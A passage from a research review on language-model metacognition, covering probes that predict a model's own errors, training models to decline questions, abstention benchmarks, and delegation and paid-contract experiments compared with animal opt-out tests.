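The probes transferred well to cities and arithmetic, less well to medals, and hardly at all to GSM8K. The text classifier did slightly better than the probes on TriviaQA, but its performance dropped much more on most of the new sets. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the model's activity contains a signal of the model's competence that is absent from the question's text.

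That conclusion is too strong, because the text classifier had no examples of the new kinds of question, whereas a language model may have learned in pretraining which ones are hard. The small model that Lin and colleagues compared with GPT-3 had the same disadvantage. A second language model would be a fairer observer, and when Ashuach and colleagues made that comparison, a model's own activity had only a small advantage, and only on factual questions.

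Probes trained on trivia classified about 50% of GSM8K questions correctly, while probes trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% correctly, so the models' activity did contain some useful information. Part of the problem was the choice of layer. In Llama 3.3 70B, the trivia direction had an AUC of 0.50 at layer 76 but 0.63 at layer 32, though choosing a layer by its score on the test set inflates the result.

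A cut-off chosen on trivia often failed on other tasks, even where the probe's ranking of questions transferred. On questions about cities, Ministral 8B's trivia-trained probe had an AUC of 0.84 but classified only 50% correctly, compared with 77% for a probe trained on cities. As with P(IK), sensitivity transferred better than calibration.

### Probing the answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, probed the answer instead. They tested four models from the Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B families on ten datasets. The signal of correctness was strongest at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, and usually in the model's middle or later layers.

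The table shows the AUC for Mistral-7b-instruct when training and testing used the same dataset. Winobias tests whether a model can work out whom a pronoun refers to without relying on gender stereotypes. The baseline needs no training. It uses the lowest score the model gave to any token in its answer, which roughly measures how likely the model was to produce that token.

| Dataset | Probe at end of question | Probe at answer | Token baseline |
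|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Winobias | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| Maths | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.71 |

When Orgad and colleagues tested each probe on the other nine datasets, most AUCs were above 0.5, but few beat the token baseline. On TriviaQA, for example, a probe trained on another dataset needed an AUC above 0.75 to beat that baseline. They also scored the probes generously, counting an AUC of 0.3 as 0.7 because the signal might be reversed in the new task, but someone using the probe on an unfamiliar task wouldn't know to reverse it.

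Probes transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two tasks that both require recalling facts or two that both require common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues infer that models have several "skill-specific" ways of encoding truthfulness rather than a universal one.

They also suggest that the transfer they did find came from information already available in the token scores. Equal AUCs don't establish this, since two methods can catch different errors and still score the same. Even if a probe only recovered the probability the model assigned to its own answer, that probability would be closer to the strength of a memory than to the wording of a question. The baseline is therefore a poor test of whether a probe picks up a private cue, though it is a good test of whether the probe is useful.

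### Training on the spread of answers

A probe can also learn to predict how much a model's answers vary, much as Steyvers and colleagues based their confidence targets on repeated answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. Semantic entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. It is 0 if all ten answers agree, 0.50 if eight mean one thing and two mean another, and 2.30 if all ten differ. The researchers then trained a linear probe, without needing labels of right and wrong, to classify each question as high or low entropy from the hidden state of a single answer.

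They compared these probes with accuracy probes, which they trained on correctness in the usual way. They tested how well both kinds of probe predicted which answers were wrong. The datasets were TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ Open, which cover general knowledge and biomedicine. For the transfer scores, they trained each probe on one dataset and tested it on the other three.

Within a dataset, the two kinds of probe were about equally good. The entropy probes' AUC ranged from 0.020 lower to 0.028 higher than the other probes', depending on the model and answer length. On new datasets, the entropy probes had a higher AUC in all six comparisons, by 0.022 to 0.105 (0.074 on average).

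For Llama-2-7B, the entropy probes also used different layers (28 to 32) from the accuracy probes (18 to 22), because those layers worked best within a dataset. This probably didn't give the entropy probes an advantage, since later work finds that middle layers transfer better than final ones.

Kossen and colleagues also gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer. The model's average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although its training had included no such passages. Like the rise in P(IK) with Wikipedia articles, this result shows that the probe wasn't just recognising hard topics.

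But some of the entropy probe's success did come from a public cue. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which allow fewer different answers, so a probe could predict Llama-2-7B's entropy there largely by recognising that kind of question. Even a perfect entropy probe will miss an error that a model nearly always repeats, because the entropy of its answers is low. When Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question, models sometimes gave the same wrong answer at least half the time.

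Kossen and colleagues suggest two reasons why entropy probes transfer better than accuracy probes. Entropy is a property of the model, so the model's activity may represent it more directly than correctness, which also depends on facts outside the model. Accuracy probes may also learn shortcuts that work only in the training set, such as which subjects the model knows well. *ICR Probe* (2025) reports that entropy probes are more sensitive to a change of dataset than the rival method it proposes, but they could still transfer better than accuracy probes.

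### Separate signals or local shortcuts

Some geometric evidence suggests that models encode correctness differently in each task. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes on seven datasets, mainly using the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions but not between those sets and questions on biology or maths. For most pairs of probes, the cosine of the angle between their directions was below 0.5, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

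Azizian and colleagues call such directions nearly orthogonal, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of only 60 degrees. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so even 0.3 would be a substantial overlap. Cosine explained only about a third of the variation in how much AUC the probes lost. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports explaining at least 95% of the variation in transfer with a version of cosine that accounts for how the activity is spread. The geometry therefore seems to matter, but ordinary angles may make directions look more separate than they are.

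*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that probes could predict errors both in trivia and in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, but the two probes' directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.13. The probe trained on the sentence task worked better on trivia than the trivia probe did on the sentence task.

Local shortcuts could produce the same results. If a model knows a lot about sport and little about opera, a probe trained on its answers can learn to detect sport, and the direction it finds will be useless in arithmetic. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that directions from their smaller, narrower datasets were mostly orthogonal, while the direction from TriviaQA, their most varied set, transferred best. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements did better on MMLU exam questions than probes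 trained on MMLU itself, which would be surprising if every task had a completely separate signal.

If shortcuts were the main problem, simpler probes might transfer better because they have less capacity to learn them, but the evidence conflicts. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared probes on seven datasets and found that more complex ones generally transferred worse. They also found that full hidden states lost more of their advantage on new tasks than compact features such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens. But Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found that linear probes could transfer much worse than small neural networks, depending on how they were trained.

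### Training on many datasets

A probe trained on many kinds of question should have fewer shortcuts available. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained probes this way and reported evidence of a shared direction. But when Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six of their datasets at a time and tested it on the seventh, its performance still dropped substantially. Even the best combination of the other six directions, found using labels from the seventh dataset, performed worse than a probe trained directly on the seventh.

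Adding more data is unlikely to help. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes performed as well when trained on 2,560 trivia questions as on about 48,500, and their scores on GSM8K stayed near chance regardless of the amount.

Stacey and colleagues trained every probe on 1,800 examples, whether from one dataset or several, to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Their score is the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as the least certain ones are removed. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0, so the values aren't comparable with AUCs. The table shows results for a small neural network that used the model's middle layer, averaged over three datasets with short answers.

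| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Several others, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| One other, same task | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Several others, different task only | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| One other, different task | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Token probabilities, no training | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Variety helped most when the training data included the same task as the test, such as other question-answering sets, raising the score by 0.20 for Llama and 0.24 for Gemma. When all the training data came from a different task, such as summarising, variety added only 0.03 and 0.09. Too little variety therefore explains part of the problem, but probably not most of it. The choice of datasets also mattered, which complicates the comparison. For both models, training on a single dataset from the same task gave a lower score than training on one from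 a different task.

The choice of layer mattered more than the variety of training datasets. When the probe was trained on several datasets from a different task, Llama's score was 0.35 at the middle layer and −0.14 at the last. Azizian and colleagues' main results come from the last layer, which may have made their probes look worse. However, they report similar results at three-quarters of the model's depth.

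Stacey and colleagues found that when answers were short, almost no probe beat the model's token probabilities outside the probe's training data. With long answers, such as summaries, the same probe scored 0.32 on familiar data for both models but no more than 0.12 elsewhere. Token probabilities didn't help there either, scoring −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma.

### Whether the model uses the direction

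A probe can work on several tasks without finding a single signal that the model uses for all of them. Suppose right and wrong trivia answers differ along one direction, and right and wrong sums along another. A probe trained on both could just add the two directions. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets, as we would expect if joint training does little more than add directions.

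Researchers can test whether a direction affects the model by changing the activity along it and checking whether the answers change. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* finds that general and task-specific directions coexist, but that changing activity along the task-specific ones affects behaviour more. It suggests that a general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence what the model writes.

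Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that when a model replied that it didn't know, its activity usually lay further towards the "wrong" end of the direction than when it answered incorrectly. This is some evidence of a link with behaviour, but only a correlation, because they didn't alter the activity.

Orgad and colleagues found that a model can also fail to use such information. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe trained on the same task to choose among them. On questions the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right, the probe's choice was in some cases 30 to 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's usual answer.

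## Abstention and opt-out choices by language models on unfamiliar tasks

Probes show that a model can contain information about its own errors and still give the wrong answer. The closest counterpart to a monkey's opt-out is therefore a model's choice to answer or decline a question. Some researchers train a model to refuse and then test it on different questions. Others describe an opt-out in the prompt, without special training, and record when the model uses it.

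### Teaching a model to say it doesn't know

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate an answer to every question, including questions it knows nothing about. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argued that this teaches models to guess. They had a model answer each training question once and sorted the questions by whether it got them right. In the main version of their method, they kept the correct answer to every question and added "I am sure" if the model had answered correctly, or "I am unsure" if it had not. In another version, they replaced the answers to the questions the model had got wrong with phrases such as "It is not known".

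In the main version, the answer before "I am unsure" is always correct in the training data. The data never includes the model's own mistakes, so the model can learn only which questions resemble those it got wrong.

In the other version, the model can either answer or decline, which gives it a real opt-out. The original model answered every question, so its results can serve as forced tests. The table compares the two for LLaMA-13B, an early open model from Meta. ParaRel contains factual questions, such as where a person was born, and MMLU contains exam questions. The researchers trained on half of the subjects in each set and tested on both halves. The last column is calculated from their published figures.

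| Test questions | Share the trained model answered | Original model's accuracy on those | Original model's accuracy on the declined ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, familiar subjects | 44% | 79% | 12% |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 30% | 69% | 20% |
| MMLU, familiar subjects | 43% | 56% | 31% |
| MMLU, new subjects | 48% | 63% | 34% |

The refusals were also selective in new subjects, though less so than in familiar subjects in ParaRel. In MMLU, the gap in accuracy was slightly larger in new subjects than in familiar ones. The smallest model, OpenLLaMA-3B, declined about 98% of MMLU questions in new subjects. That was probably the right policy, because its original version scored 25%, the same as guessing.

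The general difficulty of the questions could explain much of this. Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5, a different model, each training question five times. In 13 of 15 comparisons, GPT-3.5's answers varied more on the questions that the model in training had failed. They accept that the failed questions were generally harder. A model could therefore have learned to refuse questions that are hard for most models, without learning anything about itself.

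They also call refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to other tasks. For their main evidence, they trained three models on five datasets, using the version with "I am sure" and "I am unsure", and tested them on a sixth, HaluEval. They ranked the answers by confidence and measured average precision, which is high when correct answers are near the top. For the smallest, middle and largest models, the score was 1.7, 1.0 and 4.6 percentage points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning.

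This is modest support for such a broad claim. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, even if it is no better at ranking them. HaluEval's questions come with a passage to read, much like those in HotpotQA, one of the five training sets. When the researchers trained on some subjects in one dataset and tested on others, their method beat ordinary fine-tuning in only four of six comparisons.

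### Questions without an answer

Zhang and colleagues' models also refused nearly all questions that have no answer, such as why mice can catch cats or how long an invented animal lives. In the version with replaced answers, all three models refused at least 97% of them. However, the same models had declined between 52% and 98% of the ordinary questions in new subjects, so part of this success may reflect a general tendency to refuse. SelfAware, one of the three test sets, also includes 2,337 answerable questions that would have been useful for comparison, but Zhang and colleagues used only the unanswerable ones.

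The training also conflated two reasons for declining to answer, that the model does not know and that nobody knows. When asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, the trained model replied that the birthplace was not known, although the dataset gives it as Miami. The researchers had taken their refusal phrases from earlier work on unanswerable questions, and several of these phrases, such as "There is no scientific evidence", refer to what humans know rather than what the model knows.

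Declining a question closely resembles the animal tests only when the question has an answer but the model itself can't give it. A model can recognise that a question has no answer by understanding the question and knowing something about the world, without knowing anything about its own abilities. The same is true of the hardest level of Brown's size task, where anyone looking at the screen could see that there was nothing to find.

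*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested on a much larger scale whether models recognize unanswerable questions. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, sorted into six kinds.

- **Answer unknown:** nobody has the answer yet, as with the host of the 2050 Olympics.
- **False premise:** the question assumes something untrue, such as that some leopards have wings.
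- **Stale:** the answer may have changed since the model's training.
- **Subjective:** the answer depends on someone's opinion or experience.
- **Underspecified context:** a necessary fact is missing, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine.
- **Underspecified intent:** the user's meaning is unclear, as when someone asks when "we" last missed a tournament without naming the team.

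For several maths and science question sets, the researchers removed the background from problems, leaving only the final question. A model could abstain by saying "I don't know", asking for the missing detail, or correcting a false premise. Another model judged which responses counted as abstentions and agreed with human judges 88% of the time.

In this benchmark, whether a model should abstain depends only on the question, except when the question is stale, and even then the researchers used a single cut-off date for all models. Guessing wrong on an answerable chemistry question doesn't lower a model's abstention score, so the benchmark can't show whether a model declines answerable questions it would get wrong.

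### The effect of reasoning training

The table gives average results for some of the 20 models. Accuracy covers the answerable questions, and the last column is the share of unanswerable questions that the model abstained on.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen2.5 with reasoning training) | 0.80 | 0.43 |
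| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 with reasoning training) | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning model) | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Model size made little difference to abstention in the Llama 3.1 family. But training to reason at length before answering was associated with a drop in abstention of 28 percentage points for Qwen and 20 for Llama, which average to the 24% that Kirichenko and colleagues report. Both reasoning models often made up the missing information and then solved the resulting problem.

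They also expressed doubts while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models have some internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Part of the weakness therefore seems to be that models notice a problem but don't act on it. Steyvers and colleagues' model similarly did not use the information in its own confidence ratings when it chose between two questions.

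The test procedure may have made the drop in abstention larger. After each reasoning passage, Kirichenko and colleagues inserted words announcing a final answer, which could have encouraged the two models to give one. They tested o1 through OpenAI's service without these added words, and it abstained about as often as the ordinary models. They suspect that rewards for correct answers teach models to sound definite. But in another model family, Tülu 3, a final stage of training with such rewards lowered abstention by only one or two percentage points. The evidence is strong for these two reasoning models but doesn't establish that all reasoning training has this effect.

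### Answering or delegating

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, designed a three-stage test much closer to those used with animals. It covers 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025, none specially trained for the task.

1. The model answers every question in a baseline test. Half the material is graduate-level science and half is obscure facts, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. Its results show which questions it can answer when it has no way to decline.
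2. The model then sees a record of 50 other questions that it and an imaginary teammate have supposedly answered. The record shows how often the teammate was right.
3. For each question in the game, the model either answers or passes it to the teammate. Its goal is to maximise the team's number of right answers.

If the teammate is right 40% of the time, the model should answer whenever its own chance of being right is above 40%. A model that can judge its chances should delegate mostly questions it failed in the baseline test.

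The model could also delegate questions that merely look hard. To control for this, Ackerman recorded each question's topic, length, share of non-letter characters, and either its human difficulty rating or the type of answer it required. Where possible, the controls also included the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would get the question right. The main result is the partial correlation between baseline accuracy and the choice to answer, which is the correlation that remains after removing what these controls can predict.

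Many models had a partial correlation significantly above zero, and newer models generally did better. But the correlations were weak, and the highest for any model on any of the four question sets was 0.3. If a model got half the questions right and chose to answer half of them, a correlation of 0.3, leaving aside the controls, would mean that it answered 65% of the questions it got right and 35% of those it got wrong.

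Baseline accuracy may understate how well the models used their uncertainty, because a model can be confident and wrong. For models whose probabilities for each option were available, Ackerman therefore used entropy, which measures how evenly those probabilities are spread. The partial correlation between entropy and the choice to delegate reached nearly 0.5. This suggests that some models' choices reflected their uncertainty fairly well, even where that uncertainty predicted their errors poorly.

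How a question looked still mattered at least as much in many cases. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation did so in the opposite direction from what the model's accuracy would justify. Several models, for example, delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they had done better than average on those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better of the two players would have been alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two question sets.

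### Whether the remaining effect is private

In the standard game, the symbol for delegating competes with the possible answers. If the model doesn't strongly favor any answer, it may delegate without separately judging its chances, as Crystal and Foote proposed for monkeys. Ackerman tested this with a version in which the model first chose only whether to answer, and saw the question again if it chose to answer. This resembles Kornell and colleagues' separate betting screen. The effect was smaller but generally remained in the models tested, so direct competition between the symbols can't explain all of it.

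The controls for difficulty are less complete. A question about an obscure person can be hard even if it is short, uses only letters and belongs to an easy topic. The model's estimate of how many people would know the answer should capture some of this, but it doesn't measure how often other models fail. Another model's record on the same questions would be a better control. Ashuach and colleagues found that models mostly succeed and fail on the same factual questions, so some of the remaining correlation may come from questions that are hard for models in general.

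A model can get a weak result even when it has information about its chances of answering correctly. Some models rarely delegated, even to a teammate that had always been right. OpenAI's models were especially reluctant, and Ackerman suspects that their training had given them a preference for answering. Also, when models chose to answer a question, their answers differed from their baseline answers nearly 30% of the time, so the baseline test was an imperfect guide to what they would have got right in the game.

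### Accepting paid tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, used monetary stakes instead of a teammate. They offered models nine contracts in a row to write short Python programs. Working code earned $1, faulty code cost $1, and declining cost nothing. Before each decision, the model had to estimate its chance of success. If it accepted, it wrote the program and was told whether the program worked.

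With these payoffs, a model maximises its average profit by accepting a contract whenever its real chance of success is above one half. A hypothetical set of 100 contracts shows how overconfidence can lead it to accept contracts it should decline.

| Model's stated chance | Contracts | Programs that would work | Profit from accepting all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 32 | $24 |
| 75% | 40 | 16 | −$8 |
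| 60% | 20 | 2 | −$16 |

All the stated chances are above one half, so a model that used them to maximize expected profit would accept every contract and earn nothing. The best rule that uses only these three groups is to accept only the first, which earns $24. A model that accepted only when its stated chance was above 70% would earn $16, and raising the cut-off to 80% would earn $24. The AUC of its stated chances is 0.79 in every case, so the model can earn much more by becoming more cautious, without getting better at predicting which programs will work.

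Barkan and colleagues found a similar pattern in some real models. Every model overestimated its chances of success, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer contracts after a few rounds and made more money, but its AUC didn't improve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Even among the models whose AUC rose, most improved only slightly, so higher profit in this experiment is mainly evidence that a model learned to be careful.

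Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated chances of success. Each model had a fairly consistent cut-off for accepting, at a level that implied risk aversion. But each model wrote its percentage estimate immediately before its decision, in the same reply, so it could have made the decision fit the estimate, even if it would have decided differently without stating one.

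The choice of tasks also limits what the experiment shows about self-knowledge. To give every model an equal number of easy and hard contracts, the researchers used 271 tasks that all the tested models could solve and 193 that all of them failed. They later made small changes for two newer models, GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judge that knew only which tasks are hard for models in general could have chosen every contract correctly. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether models use private cues, though it is a good test of how they make decisions under known payoffs.

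The researchers also prevented the models from reasoning before they decided, because otherwise a model might have solved the task first. In a separate experiment with longer programming tasks, the researchers allowed reasoning, and the reasoning models were no better than the others at predicting their success. All of these models were available by the end of 2025, and later ones may judge their chances differently.

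### What instructions supply

Using an uncertainty response on the first trial of a new task is much weaker evidence of transfer in a language model than in a monkey. A monkey has to learn from rewards what a thumbs-down symbol does, so if it uses the symbol appropriately in a new task, something it learned has carried over. A language model can be told in one sentence that a certain letter passes the question to a teammate, and using that letter on the first question may show only that it understood the sentence. Researchers therefore have to rely on whether the model declines the right questions.

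Instructions can also suggest which questions a model should decline. Barkan and colleagues told the models that some contracts were very challenging and that they should decline any on which they weren't confident. They added that an earlier failure on an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence. A model that became more cautious after losing money may have been following this advice rather than learning from the losses. The advice might also explain some of the apparent risk aversion.

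Kirichenko and colleagues likewise got both ordinary and reasoning models to abstain more often with a prompt that described when to say "I don't know" or ask for clarification. They doubt that this fixed the models' underlying reasoning about uncertainty. The prompt specified the kinds of question to look for, much as an experimenter might tell a person which displays in a perceptual task are impossible.

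A model can understand an instruction and still not follow it. Zhang and colleagues told their untrained models that they could refuse, but the original LLaMA-13B still answered between 72% and 95% of the questions that had no answer. Misunderstanding the opt-out is a less likely explanation for failure in current models than in a monkey that has seen the opt-out symbol only beside circles. An ingrained preference for answering is still a possible explanation, as it is for the models that rarely delegated.

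Testing a model with a novel response still has some advantages over asking it for a confidence rating. A model has been trained on many examples of people saying how sure they are, so its rating could imitate what a person would say about a similar question. In most of Ackerman's comparisons, choices in the delegation game followed entropy more closely than the models' confidence ratings did, and depended less on how hard the questions looked. But the choices depended more on apparent difficulty again when Ackerman replaced the teammate with an option to pass (with one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one), so even a small change in how the opt-out works can affect which cues a model uses.

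An experimenter could make the test more like a monkey's by leaving the opt-out unexplained. The prompt would offer two meaningless words, one that submits the model's answer and one that skips the question for a small guaranteed reward. The model would have to learn what each word did from the outcomes of a series of trivia questions. The experimenter would then switch to arithmetic and give no further feedback. Testing two models on problems that only one of them can solve would help rule out the possibility that they skip problems simply because the problems look hard.
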